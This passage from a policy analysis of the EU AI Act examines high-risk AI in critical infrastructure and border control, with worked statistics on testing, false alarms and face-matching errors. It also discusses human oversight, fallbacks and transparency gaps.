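| Gas | No example | Predicting pipeline maintenance |
| Heating | No example | Robots that patrol a heating plant |
| Electricity | Detecting anomalies to support decisions on load distribution, grid stability or shutdown; guarding the site with cameras and radar | Forecasting demand; warning of outages; forecasting grid imbalances; checking photographs of installed meters |
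| Digital | Controlling fire alarms in a cloud computing centre | Predicting network load |

Tools used solely for cybersecurity are also out, in every sector, because recital 55 excludes them.

The network operator's grid monitor fits two of these examples. It is high-risk if it supports decisions on critical functions such as grid stability, but not if it warns the control room of a coming outage as one safeguard among several. A warning about an overloaded line does both. The European Commission says its examples are not exhaustive and may be updated, so the final guidelines may clarify which one applies. Until then, the operator would be prudent to treat its monitor as high-risk.

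### Does the line follow the risk?

The Commission excludes the outage warning tool because it does not act on its own, the grid can run safely without it, and a wrong warning creates no outage. The last reason applies only to false alarms. A missed warning can be much worse, and the Commission itself counts false negatives as malfunctions in its guidance on products.

The North American blackout of August 2003 shows the danger. Alarm software at FirstEnergy, an Ohio electricity company, failed without alerting anyone. The control room did not know for more than an hour, while three high-voltage lines failed one after another. About 50 million people lost power, according to the joint US–Canadian task force on the blackout. The software was not AI, and the Commission could reply that an alarm system that a control room depends on is essential and therefore within the rules. But operators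 come to depend on a warning tool after it has worked well for years, whatever its original documented role.

The draft's reasons also conflict with one another. The European Commission excludes the traffic maintenance tool partly because the system can function without it, yet it calls the bridge detector a safety component while noting that the bridge can be managed without it. It excludes the patrol robot because the robot can only detect problems, although detection is the first safety function on the Commission's own list. It excludes one grid tool because a human operator checks the anomalies the tool finds, although its general rule is that adding a person does not change how a system is classified.

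Forecasts are the hardest case, because a wrong one does harm only in combination with something else. Suppose a network operator expects demand of 1,000 megawatts one evening and keeps another 100 in reserve, but its forecasting model has underestimated the cold and demand reaches 1,070. The reserve covers the extra 70, and nobody notices. If a 50-megawatt generator then fails, the operator is 20 megawatts short and has to cut off some customers. With a correct forecast, it would have scheduled enough power to cover the generator's failure.

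The draft acknowledges that a bad forecast of grid imbalances can affect grid stability and disrupt the electricity supply, but it excludes such forecasts because there is no "direct link" between the system and the harm. Some limit is needed because almost everything an electricity company does eventually affects the grid, and if every contribution counted, the rules would cover weather data and staff rosters. Requiring a direct link is workable where independent equipment stands between the forecast and the harm.

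A test that looks mainly at physical damage to the network works less well where the harm is the loss of supply. Protection equipment saves a power line by disconnecting it, which preserves the line's physical integrity but leaves the people it serves without electricity. A long winter blackout can kill people even if the network is undamaged. Recital 55 is meant to address failures that endanger life and health on a large scale and disrupt ordinary social and economic life, so the test is narrower than its purpose.

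The draft is more convincing on backups. Under the draft, providers deciding whether a system is a safety component should consider whether a redundant system protects the infrastructure and could prevent the harm. This gives the network operator a reason to keep a good independent backup. The operator should also have to show that the backup works, which the draft does not expressly require.

### Learning from failures that rarely happen

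For covered systems, Article 10 requires representative data, but in infrastructure the most important events have the fewest records. Suppose a network has 500 large transformers and one in 200 fails dangerously each year. That is 25 failures in a decade, spread over several makes and kinds of fault. Ten years of training data would then include millions of normal hours and perhaps three examples of a particular fault.

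Good maintenance further reduces the number of failures on record. If engineers replace a transformer because it shows warning signs, they never learn whether it would have failed, much as an employer never learns how rejected applicants would have performed. The data therefore contain few failures of the kind that engineers already recognise, and the program may treat those warning signs as harmless.

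The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) lists further obstacles in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). *Operational technology* means the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment. CISA warns that industrial sites often have outdated, proprietary or custom-built systems, and that it is difficult to collect good sensor data across a scattered network or to capture safety-related edge cases. A model also loses accuracy when the plant changes, for instance when the operator alters a process.

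Sensor readings also drift with age. If a water company's pressure gauge reads 0.05 bar lower each year, a normal pressure of 4 bar will appear as 3.7 after six years, and a program that treats anything below 3.8 as a leak will report one constantly. If engineers lower the threshold to stop the alarms and then fit a new gauge, the program will miss small leaks. CISA recommends training staff to check AI output against other evidence, such as vibration, temperature or voltage readings and their own senses.

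### How many clean tests are enough?

Suppose the grid monitor has caught every dangerous fault in its tests. How low can the operator assume its failure rate to be? If the monitor misses each fault with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that it catches all *n* faults is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

The largest *p* that is still plausible, at the usual 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%. Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

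*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. After 30 faults without a miss, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 10%, and after 300 it could be as high as 1%. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, the operator needs about 30,000 faults without a miss. If the monitor misses one, the number rises to about 47,000.

A trial here means a dangerous fault. If the network has three a year, collecting 30,000 would take 10,000 years. The monitor could run for 30,000 minutes without a fault in three weeks, but that would not test whether it recognises faults. Those minutes would not even be 30,000 independent tests for false alarms, since each minute resembles the one before.

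Adding a separate safeguard can reduce the testing an AI monitor needs, because the monitor no longer has to be as reliable. Suppose the monitor misses 1 fault in 100 and a separate relay, a device that disconnects a faulty line, fails 1 time in 1,000. If they fail independently, both fail together only once in 100,000 faults. The operator then needs about 300 trials without a miss to establish the monitor's miss rate, instead of 30,000. This calculation doesn't hold if both devices read the same sensor, because a broken sensor would disable them together.

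### Simulators, other sites and live monitoring

A simulator can produce 30,000 faults in a few days, but the results apply to the faults engineers included, in the proportions they chose. They provide little evidence of how the monitor handles drifting sensors or miswired cables unless the simulator includes those faults. CISA recommends starting with quick, simple simulations, then moving to realistic test systems with real hardware, and only then to the live network.

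Data from other operators would supply real faults. If a hundred similar networks each had three dangerous faults a year, together they would collect 300, enough to show a miss rate below 1%. Pooled data help only as far as the networks are alike, and a monitor that fails at one unusual site may still look excellent in the pooled figures. Sharing network data also carries a security risk that sharing hiring data does not. CISA warns that network diagrams and equipment lists are highly valuable to attackers, and that gathering operational data in one place helps them plan more precise attacks. The operator would do best to retest a model developed with pooled data on its own network's past faults, even though there are few of them.

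Monitoring after deployment can correct problems the tests missed, but slowly. Suppose a software update raises the monitor's miss rate from 1% to 10% and the network has 12 dangerous faults a year. The monitor would still have a 28% chance (0.9¹²) of catching all 12, so a whole year could pass without a missed fault. The operator therefore has to watch for earlier signals: readings unlike the training data, disagreement between the monitor and older alarms, or a sudden change in how often the monitor raises an alarm. The operator can also feed recorded faults into a copy of the system every month and count how many the copy catches.

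The Act requires providers, including the operator in this example, to monitor their systems on the market. According to the recitals to the European Union's Omnibus, the Commission must publish guidance and a voluntary template for the monitoring plan by 2 September 2027. The duties begin three months later.

### Hours, minutes and milliseconds

How much a person can usefully do depends on how much time she has. When an AI system proposes next week's maintenance or tomorrow's generation schedule, an engineer has hours to compare the proposal with another forecast, ask a colleague and reject it if necessary. This oversight resembles a recruiter's review of a shortlist, and the main danger is that the engineer stops checking the proposals.

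A control room operator may have only minutes to act. Suppose an overloaded line can carry the extra current for 15 minutes before it overheats, and the grid monitor recommends moving load to another line. The operator has to notice the alarm, check that the overload is real, work out whether the other line can take the load, and act. If the system takes ten of those minutes to raise the alarm, she can still follow the recommendation but has too little time to judge whether she should. To make her oversight effective, the provider should therefore test how early the warning comes as well as how accurate it is.

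When a power line short-circuits, protection equipment has to disconnect it in about a tenth of a second, which is too little time for anyone to approve the action. People can only oversee the equipment by deciding beforehand when it should act, testing it, and examining the record after each event. If an AI system adjusts the settings itself, they also have to limit the adjustment. For example, they might allow it to choose any trip current between 400 and 600 amperes and have a simpler device enforce that range.

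The layers of oversight that Gaube and colleagues propose suit protection equipment well, because they include people who study a system's behaviour over days or weeks and have it changed. Nearly all oversight of such equipment happens in this slower layer. An overseer cannot override a relay's output in a particular case, and requiring this would make the grid more dangerous. Article 14 allows for this, since providers must give overseers the listed abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate".

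CISA is wary of cases where AI controls equipment directly and a problem can grow before anybody notices. It advises operators to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, and to require a person to step in at set points, such as when a threshold is crossed or a second sensor gives a conflicting reading. It also warns that AI may be too slow for some control tasks, especially if data have to travel to a cloud service and back.

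CISA is strictest about large language models. It says they "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology because they can invent plausible but false information. That advice dates from December 2025, and the models have become much more reliable since. A network operator that wanted to rely on one would still need a record of how it handled the 300 or 30,000 faults required by the rule of three, and good results in mathematics or programming would not count towards that total.

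### A stop button needs something to stop to

Under Article 14, an overseer must be able to halt the system "in a safe state". This is easy for some equipment. A gas boiler can close its valve, and traffic lights can flash amber or return to fixed timings.

A power grid or water network has no safe stopped state, because people depend on it to keep running. If an AI controls a water company's pumps and the overseer stops both, the pressure falls, and polluted groundwater can seep into leaking pipes. If she stops only the AI and the pumps hold their last setting, a setting chosen at three in the morning may not meet demand at seven, when many people shower. She needs another way to run the pumps, either older automatic controls or staff who can do it by hand.

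CISA asks operators to build in a mechanism that returns any AI-enabled process to conventional automation or manual control, set performance thresholds that trigger the return, and write procedures for bypassing or replacing the AI. This goes further than the wording of Article 14, which requires a safe state but not a description of how the service continues afterwards.

A fallback can also become unusable even if nobody changes it. Suppose an AI system controls power flows so precisely that the operator can load its lines to 95% of capacity, when the old controls allowed only 80%. If the AI fails on a busy evening, the old controls take over a network loaded beyond what they can manage. The operator has to either reduce the load before switching to the old controls, or stay within the 80% limit and give up some of the benefit it bought the AI for. The operator can only know that the fallback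 still works by using it from time to time.

### What happens to people in control rooms

Manual control works as a fallback only if operators can still run the system by hand. Bainbridge questioned whether they can in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), an essay about process plants and aircraft. An experienced operator who has spent years monitoring an automatic plant may have lost the skill to run it. She also has to take over when something unusual has happened, which takes more skill than normal operation.

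Bainbridge pointed out that operators need to know the plant's current state to take over, and that they build up this knowledge by controlling it. In the plants she described, they came in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who has only fifteen minutes to save a line does not have time for this. Automatic controls can also hide a fault by compensating for it until they reach their limit, so that the operator takes over a plant already in serious trouble. She suggested that operators run the plant by hand briefly in each shift or, where that is impractical, practise on a simulator.

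Later experiments partly support her view. *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) combined the results of 18 experiments. The more a task was automated, the better people performed in routine operation, but the worse they performed when the automation failed and the less they understood of the situation. These problems were most likely when the automation went beyond analysing information and began to select actions. A grid monitor that recommends which switch to open is therefore riskier than one that only points out an unusual voltage.

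Seeing an automated aid fail during training seems to help operators oversee it. In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (2008), Bahner, Hüper and Manzey had 24 people run a simulated process plant with an aid that diagnosed faults. Participants checked too few of the readings needed to verify its advice, and those who followed a wrong diagnosis had checked especially few. People who had met failures of the aid during training checked more, though not enough to remove the risk. With 24 participants, the study can't show how large the benefit would be for professionals, but it supports letting operators see the system fail before they rely on it.

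Too many alarms can overwhelm even an attentive operator. In the last 11 minutes before the 1994 explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, two operators faced 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds, according to Britain's Health and Safety Executive. AI could help by grouping alarms that have the same cause, but it can also add alarms of its own.

Suppose the grid monitor checks the network once a minute, or 525,600 times a year, and raises a false alarm in one check out of a thousand. It will produce about 526 false alarms. If the network has five dangerous faults that year and the monitor catches four, fewer than 1% of its alarms will be real. An operator who dismissed every alarm would be right more than 99% of the time but would miss all four faults. To make half of the alarms real, the monitor would have to raise a false one only about once in 130,000 checks. This is why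 CISA wants operators to compare the number of false alarms with the number of real events, and why a vendor's claim of 99.9% accuracy is little help in judging whether an alarm is real.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from older automation, and much of it from simulators. Far fewer experiments have tested modern AI with working grid, rail or plant operators than with doctors. CISA lists lost skills, overreliance and alarm errors among the risks but cites no experiments that measure them. The old findings probably still apply, since they concern people more than software. An AI system that explains its advice in plain language might keep operators better informed than a 1983 control panel did, or it might persuade them more easily when it is wrong.

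### Binding and narrow, or broad and voluntary

CISA issued the guidance with the FBI, the National Security Agency and cybersecurity agencies from Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance is not binding, but its scope is much wider than that of point 2. It covers AI in operational technology even if the state has not designated the operator and the system does not protect anything directly.

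The Commission's draft leaves predictive maintenance outside the high-risk class in both of its examples, while CISA uses it to demonstrate how an operator should assess an AI project. In CISA's invented case, a company wants to detect generator failures 30 days ahead, cut downtime by 25% and reduce maintenance costs by 15%. It requires that false alarms be rare and that staff can act on the alerts. But the only risk named in the example is replacing equipment too early. Its measures of success do not include the share of failures the system misses, so an operator that copied them could meet every target and still lose a generator without warning.

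CISA also asks operators to consider whether they need AI at all or whether an established technology would do, which Articles 10 and 14 do not address. It advises them to have vendors disclose the AI in their products, ask whether the equipment can work without a constant internet connection, and secure the right to switch AI features off. Some industrial devices now come with AI built in, so an operator that does not ask may acquire an AI system without having arranged for anyone to oversee it.

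For many operators, this voluntary advice will matter more than the Act for years. Control equipment often stays in service for decades, and the high-risk rules do not apply to a privately owned network's system from before December 2027 unless its design changes significantly.

### What the public cannot see

Under the Act, outsiders can learn less about AI in infrastructure than about AI in hiring. Infrastructure operators are exempt from the fundamental rights impact assessment, and the right to an explanation does not cover their systems. Under Article 49, providers register high-risk infrastructure systems with national authorities, not in the public EU database. There is good reason to keep these entries private, because a public list of the AI that protects each country's grid would interest attackers.

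The greater gap is that a provider that concludes its product is not a safety component doesn't have to write down its reasons or register, because the product never enters Annex III. A provider that uses the filter for minor tasks must do both. The network operator could decide that its monitor merely informs the control room, and no authority would learn of the decision unless it asked.

Accident reports may not fill the gap. Even for a high-risk system, an infrastructure failure counts as a serious incident in its own right only if the disruption is serious and *irreversible*. An operator could argue that a blackout repaired in six hours is reversible, and so need not be reported under the Act unless it also caused serious harm of another kind.

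## What do the rules change at borders?

A mistake in border control usually harms foreigners, who cannot vote in the country that made it. It may make a tourist miss her holiday or send a refugee back to persecution. Point 7 of Annex III classifies four uses of AI as high-risk when migration, asylum or border authorities use it, or when others use it on their behalf. The European Commission's draft guidelines give examples of each use.

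| Use | High-risk | Outside the use, or exempt |
|---|---|---|
| Polygraphs and similar tools | Rating a traveller's credibility during an interview; analysing a visa applicant's voice for signs of lying | Transcribing or translating the interview |
| Assessing the risk a person poses | Scoring travellers for extra checks; ranking visa applicants by how likely they are to overstay | Forecasting migration flows; selecting a whole flight for health tests |
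| Helping to examine asylum, visa and residence applications | Judging whether a story is plausible; inferring a person's origin from recorded speech | Answering applicants' questions; sorting files into fixed folders |
| Detecting, recognising or identifying people | Matching live camera images with a database; spotting people near a land border or hidden in vehicles | Search and rescue; estimating the length of queues |

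Whether a system is high-risk depends on how the authority intends to use its output. A system that detects a car taking unusually long between two points is high-risk if it raises an alert about a named traveller. Under the draft, it is not high-risk if it only sends the car for a technical inspection, even if guards then check the passengers as a matter of routine.

Annex III excludes the verification of travel documents from the fourth use. A program that looks for unusual ink or a *morphed* photograph (a blend of two faces that lets two people share a passport) is therefore not high-risk at a passport booth. But the draft classifies the same program as high-risk when an official uses it to examine a visa or asylum application, because it then assesses the reliability of evidence.

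The exemption for interview software may be too broad. Under the draft, tools that translate interviews and tools that highlight word-for-word differences between two statements can both pass the filter for minor tasks. If an asylum seeker mentions the same cousin in two interviews and the first tool translates the word as "brother" the second time, the other tool highlights the difference, and the official sees a contradiction that the applicant never made. The draft treats the tools as one high-risk system if they are connected and together influence the decision, but an authority could buy and run them separately.

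In a pilot of a tool that summarises asylum interviews, the UK Home Office removed 9% of the summaries because they were inaccurate or lacked references to the transcript (*Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process*, 2025).

### Lie detectors

The AI Act does not ban lie detectors at borders. In 2023 the European Parliament wanted to prohibit emotion recognition in border management, but the final text prohibits it only at work and in education. The European Commission acknowledges documented risks of inaccuracy and bias in these tools, and warns that officials may rely on them too much even when they make the final decision themselves.

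The EU has funded such a tool. From 2016 to 2019 it spent about €4.5 million on iBorderCtrl, a research project with pilots in Hungary, Greece and Latvia. Travellers would answer questions from an animated border guard through a webcam before their journey. Software analysed their small facial movements and calculated how likely they were to be lying, so that guards could decide whom to check more closely.

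*Intelligent Deception Detection through Machine Based Interviewing* (O'Shea, Crockett and colleagues, 2018) describes an early test of a deception-detection system. About 30 volunteers packed a suitcase and either told the truth about its contents or lied. The system classified roughly three-quarters of them correctly. At that accuracy, if 10 of 1,000 travellers lied, it would flag seven or eight of the liars and nearly 250 honest people.

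A journalist from The Intercept tried the system at the Serbian–Hungarian border and answered honestly, but it classified four of her 16 answers as false (Gallagher and Jona, 2019, *We Tested Europe's New Lie Detector for Travelers*). She learned this only by requesting her data under data protection law. One traveller's result reveals little about the error rate, but her experience shows how hard it would be for travellers to find out that they had been wrongly flagged.

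Article 10 may be a bigger obstacle to such products than Article 14. The data must reflect the setting in which the authority will use the system, and volunteers with nothing at stake do not resemble frightened people at a border. Recording real travellers would not solve this, because nobody knows for certain which of them lied. A provider would therefore find it hard to show that its labels were correct "to the best extent possible".

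The court case about iBorderCtrl concerned access to documents. Patrick Breyer, a German politician, asked the EU agency that funded the project for papers including its ethical and legal assessments. The agency refused most of the request, citing the commercial interests of the project's partners. In December 2021 the EU's General Court ruled that the agency had withheld too much, but it did not accept that the public interest overrode those commercial interests. The Court of Justice dismissed Breyer's appeal in September 2023. Neither court ruled on whether iBorderCtrl's lie detector was lawful.

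### Two people must confirm a match

Article 14(5) adds a safeguard for *remote biometric identification*, which means finding out who somebody is by comparing their face or another physical feature with a database, without their active involvement and typically at a distance. The safeguard does not cover an electronic gate that compares a traveller's face with her passport, because the gate only verifies that she is who she claims to be.

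The authority may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. Article 12 requires the system to log when it was used, the database searched, the images that produced a match and the people who verified it.

This check matters because few travellers are on any watchlist. Suppose a million people pass through an airport and 100 of them are on the list. The system recognises 99% of those 100 and wrongly matches one in every 1,000 of the others. That produces 99 genuine matches and about 1,000 false ones, so about ten out of eleven matches are wrong, even though the system classifies 99.9% of travellers correctly.

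Now suppose officers compare the photographs. White, Kemp and colleagues (2014) found in *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* that passport officers accepted 14% of photographs that showed somebody else. The table is based on that figure and on the assumption that each officer confirms 90% of genuine matches.

| Stage | Genuine matches | False matches | Share that are genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
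| System alone | 99 | 1,000 | 9% |
| One officer confirms | 89 | 140 | 39% |
| Two officers confirm | 80 | 20 | 80% |

The second officer saves 120 people from being wrongly stopped. But together the two officers also dismiss 19 of the 99 people who really are on the list, which is a serious problem if they are dangerous.

The benefit also depends on the officers making mistakes independently, and they may not. A face recognition system picks out people who look alike, so its false matches are harder to reject than random pairs. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) had people search for a face in lists of candidates that such a system had selected from passport photographs. For adult faces, they were wrong more than half the time. Passport officers who used the system every day did no better than students, while specially trained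 facial examiners were 20 percentage points more accurate. Two officers without that training may therefore be a weaker safeguard than one examiner.

The two-person rule in Article 14(5) does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. This exception is large because authorities have most reason to identify people from a distance in these fields. A legislator could argue that a small border post has only one officer on duty at night, or that a suspect will have left before a second officer responds. But the Act does not require an alternative, such as confirmation by a remote examiner, or give criteria for deciding that the rule is disproportionate. The other requirements of Article 14 still apply, so one person must at least be able to disregard the match.

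Border authorities already have experience with unreliable matches. Under a 2016 directive, EU countries screen air passengers' booking data against databases and risk criteria. In a 2022 judgment on that directive, *Ligue des droits humains*, the Court of Justice noted that at least five out of six people flagged by the automated screening in 2018 and 2019 turned out to be wrong matches when officials reviewed them individually. The officials caught those errors, which is good evidence for human review, but the figure doesn't include any errors they missed.

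### One traveller's application

Once it launches, the European Travel Information and Authorisation System (ETIAS) will require visitors who do not need a visa to obtain permission online before they travel. The EU postponed the launch indefinitely in August 2026, as Euronews' *Europe delays ETIAS travel permit again* (2026) reported. Corry's *European Union postpones ETIAS launch indefinitely* (2026) attributes the delay to technical failures in the Entry/Exit System, the database that records when foreign visitors enter and leave. Corry's *ETIAS launch delayed again as border control warns of scam sites* (2026) reported that the application portal was still closed in mid-October. On 12 November, *ЕУ СÈ УШТЕ НЕМА ДАТУМ* (2026), from the Macedonian news outlet Вечер, reported that the launch was expected in 2027 but still had no date.

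The procedure is set out in Regulation (EU) 2018/1240. Suppose that Ana, a teacher from Brazil, wants to spend two weeks in Portugal. She pays the fee of €20, which Rowland (2026), in *ETIAS*, confirms, and enters her passport details, address, education and occupation. She also answers questions about serious criminal convictions, stays in war zones and past orders to leave a country. Then the following happens:

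1. The central system compares her details with EU, Europol and Interpol databases, a watchlist and a set of screening rules. If it finds nothing, it grants the authorisation automatically. When the Commission proposed ETIAS in 2016, it expected about 95% of applications to pass in this way.
2. If there is a hit, staff at Frontex, the EU's border agency, have 12 hours to check whether it really concerns Ana. If the alert is about another woman with the same name, they delete the hit and the system grants the authorisation.
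3. If the hit is correct, or doubts remain, the file goes to an official in the responsible member state. She sees the application, any linked earlier applications and the hits. She can ask Ana for documents, consult other countries or Europol, and invite her to an interview.
4. The official grants or refuses the authorisation, normally within 96 hours of the application, though an interview can extend this to about a month.

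The official must refuse Ana entry if somebody has reported the passport stolen or if a member state has banned Ana from entering. In most other cases, the official assesses the risk herself. If she refuses entry, she must give the grounds, and Ana can appeal in the country that refused her.

The screening rules, the part most like a hiring tool, compare applicants with risk profiles built from age range, sex, nationality, place of residence, education and occupation. A hit means that the applicant resembles people who have caused problems before, even if the applicant has done nothing wrong. The Regulation prohibits profiles based solely on sex or age, and profiles that use information revealing race, religion or certain other traits. It also forbids refusing anyone automatically because of a hit and requires an individual assessment in every case.

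ETIAS law already requires a human decision. The AI Act's oversight and data duties could add evidence of how often each profile is wrong, such as whether one in three people with this hit had overstayed or one in 300. Without that evidence, the official has little to weigh against the hit, and Ana can hardly disprove that she statistically resembles people who overstayed.

Whether the AI Act will apply to the screening rules depends on how the authorities produce the profiles. If staff write them by hand and the software only compares fields, the rules may not be an AI system. But if an AI system derives the profiles from past data and ordinary software then applies them to named travellers, the draft guidelines treat the whole arrangement as high-risk. The European Commission's example, which combines overstay rates by route and season with a simple rules engine, is close to the ETIAS design.

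### Two British tools

The AI Act does not bind the United Kingdom, but a Home Office tool shows how human decisions can work in practice. From 2015 the department used a "streaming tool" that rated visa applications red, amber or green, partly by nationality, though an official still decided every case.

The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, a charity, challenged the tool in court with the legal campaign group Foxglove. They argued that the Home Office kept a secret list of suspect nationalities. Officials treated applicants from those countries with more scepticism, took longer over their cases and refused them far more often. The campaigners also described a feedback loop in which past refusals helped justify a high rating for later applicants from the same country.

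The Home Office stopped using the tool in August 2020 and promised to redesign it, but did not accept the allegations, and no court ruled on them. A high refusal rate among red applications does not prove bias, because an accurate tool would also produce one. To distinguish bias from accuracy, a researcher would have to give officials similar applications with different ratings, which nobody appears to have done.

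The second tool, Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), recommends which cases immigration enforcement officials should deal with next and what action they should consider. The charity Privacy International obtained documents about it through freedom of information requests and published them with *Automating the hostile environment* (2024). According to Booth's *AI tool could influence Home Office immigration decisions, critics say* (2024) in The Guardian, officials accept a recommendation by clicking one button and confirming that other records are up to date, but to reject one they must write an explanation and tick boxes to give reasons.

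Privacy International fears that this design encourages officials to rubber-stamp recommendations. The experiment by Beck and colleagues gives this some support, since people rejected fewer of an AI's figures when they had to type in a correction. The Home Office replies that officials review every recommendation and that the tool makes work more efficient. The published documents do not show how often officials reject recommendations or whether they reject the right ones, so they do not settle the matter. Requiring officials to give reasons for accepting as well as rejecting a recommendation would remove the imbalance, but it would take more time.

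The Act might not apply if an EU country used either tool. The Home Office describes IPIC as rules-based, and the streaming tool seems to have been simple too, so they may not count as AI systems. Article 14 might then not cover the two-button design it seems best suited to prevent, and applicants would have to rely on data protection and equality law.

### Wrong records and missing outcomes

Article 10 covers the data that providers use to build and test a system, but not the records that the system consults when a traveller arrives. If a clerk in one country misspells a name in a shared database, a guard in another may stop the wrong person, even if the training data were good. Article 26 gives deployers duties for input data but does not expressly require them to correct such errors. The duty to correct them comes from data protection law and the laws that set up each database.

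The scale of the data quality problem is uncertain. In *EU information systems supporting border control*, the European Court of Auditors (2019) examined the Schengen Information System, which countries use to share alerts about people and objects. Automated monthly checks had raised about 3 million warnings of possible quality problems in some 82 million records. Some of these warnings may not be errors, and the checks cannot detect a correctly spelled name attached to the wrong person.

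Labels taken from past enforcement cause a different problem. Suppose 10,000 people from each of two countries visit, and 200 from each overstay. The police check half of the visitors from the first country and a tenth of those from the second, so they find 100 overstayers from the first and 20 from the second. A model trained on these records will rate visitors from the first country as five times as risky. If the police then check them even more often, next year's data will seem to confirm the rating.

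The Entry/Exit System could reduce this bias, because it calculates overstays for all registered visitors instead of only those the police stop. But if it fails to record an exit, a traveller who left on time looks like an overstayer. ETIAS will base some of its risk profiles on these statistics, so the technical failures that delayed ETIAS could also affect the quality of its screening.

Face recognition also makes more errors for some groups than for others. The most thorough study is still *Face Recognition Vendor Test Part 3*, by Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They tested 189 algorithms on about 18 million photographs of more than 8 million people. When the algorithms compared two photographs, the rate of false matches often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to 100. It tended to be highest for people from West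 and East Africa and East Asia, and lowest for Eastern Europeans. Some algorithms developed in China did well on East Asian faces, which suggests that the training data matter. The rate of missed matches varied much less, usually by a factor below three.

NIST continues to test newer algorithms and publishes their error rates by sex, age and region of birth, so an authority can look up the product it plans to buy. The choice of product matters. In the 2019 study, the algorithms that treated groups most equally when searching a database were also among the most accurate. But a recent product can still do badly. In 2025, Britain's National Physical Laboratory tested an algorithm that the police used to search a database. At one setting, it returned false matches in 0.04% of searches for white people, 4% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people.

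Even a smaller gap has large effects at an airport. Suppose the system checks a million travellers, of whom 100,000 belong to a group that it wrongly matches at a rate of one in 1,000. For everyone else, the rate is one in 10,000. The group would have 100 false matches and the other 900,000 travellers would have 90. A tenth of the travellers would therefore face more than half of the wrongful stops, and the overall error rate of about 0.02% would not reveal the disparity.

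Border authorities rarely learn whether a refusal was right, because the applicant never travels, just as employers never see how rejected applicants would have performed. Successful appeals reveal some wrong refusals, but many people never appeal, particularly those abroad.

Random sampling is easier for extra checks than for refusals. If guards sent a small random sample of unflagged travellers for the same second check as the flagged ones, they could compare how often the check found a problem in each group. This would show whether the tool does better than chance, but it would also delay some innocent people.

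### The register that the public cannot read

Article 49 requires high-risk systems for migration, asylum and border control to be registered in a secure, non-public section of the EU database. Only the European Commission and the responsible supervisory authorities can read these entries. For EU agencies such as Frontex, that authority is the European Data Protection Supervisor.

The secret entries also contain less than the public ones, so a supervisor who wants the missing information has to ask for the file. Under the amended text published by Osborne Clarke, providers do not have to describe how the system works or what data it uses, and the authorities that use it do not have to summarise their fundamental rights assessment. If a provider has exempted a border system through the filter for minor tasks, the entry does not have to name the condition the provider relied on.

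Article 77, as amended by the European Union in 2026, lets bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, request documents through the market surveillance authority. The authority must obtain the documents from the provider or the border agency if necessary. Lawyers, journalists and researchers cannot request documents this way.

A traveller may also have trouble using her rights to notice and an explanation, because Article 2 applies the Act to affected persons "located in the Union". A border agency has to meet its duties wherever the traveller is, but it could argue that somebody who applied for a visa from Lagos or São Paulo cannot claim an explanation. The courts have not decided this point.

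### A later deadline for the large databases

Article 111(1) gives extra time to AI components of the EU's large databases for borders, migration and security. They include the Schengen Information System, the Visa Information System, the asylum fingerprint database Eurodac, the Entry/Exit System and ETIAS. The Digital Omnibus replaced the second paragraph of Article 111 and left the first unchanged, so the original dates still apply to these components. For ETIAS, this has an odd result:

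| When an AI component of ETIAS enters service | When it must comply |
|---|---|
| Before 2 August 2027 | By 31 December 2030 |
| From 2 August to 1 December 2027 | By 2 August 2030, or earlier if its design changes significantly |
| From 2 December 2027 | From the start |

A component that starts in July 2027 would therefore have nearly five months longer than one that starts in September. It could also keep the later deadline after a redesign, because the first paragraph does not mention significant changes. However, a court might regard a thoroughly rebuilt component as a new system. The legislators may have overlooked the gap when they moved the other dates. The gap gives the authorities a reason to launch before August 2027, even if the system would benefit from more testing.

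Until then, the Act has only a weak effect on these databases. Anyone who evaluates one under the law that governs it must take the Act's requirements into account, but does not have to enforce them.

### The case for secrecy and speed

Border authorities have good reasons to keep some information secret. If ETIAS published its risk profiles, smugglers could tell their customers which occupation and address to enter. Criminals who knew which database a camera searches, or how similar two faces must be to produce a match, could try to avoid detection.

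Speed also matters to travellers and applicants. ETIAS should approve most people within minutes, which no office of human examiners could do. Asylum seekers can wait years for a decision, often without permission to work. In the Home Office's pilot, the summary tool saved officials an average of 23 minutes per case. Applicants would benefit if officials spent that time on difficult cases, but officials who have to check the summary against the transcript may lose much of the time saved.

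These arguments justify hiding the profiles and thresholds, but they are much weaker reasons to hide that a system exists, who supplies it, or how often it is wrong about different groups. NIST publishes error rates for named commercial algorithms. Knowing that one of them makes more mistakes about women from East Africa is of little use to a smuggler, but it could be very useful to a lawyer whose client was wrongly stopped. In the iBorderCtrl case, the agency relied on the commercial interests of the project's partners to justify secrecy, and those interests have nothing to do with security.

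## Have earlier rules of this kind worked?

Nobody has yet had to comply with Articles 10 and 14 of the AI Act, so the best guide to their likely effect is the record of older, narrower laws. Judging each law means asking what it required, who complied, who checked, and whether outcomes for people changed. These questions need separate answers because an employer can publish every notice a law requires and still reject the same applicants.

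### New York City's bias audits

The closest precedent in hiring is the City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021). It bars employers and employment agencies from using an automated tool to screen candidates for jobs or promotions in the city unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year, the employer has published a summary of the results, and the candidates have received a notice. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) has enforced the law since 5 July 2023.

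The auditor calculates an *impact ratio* for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two. This ratio, also used in the four-fifths rule, is the group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. If the tool produces scores, the city's rules require the auditor to compare the share of each group that scores above the median.

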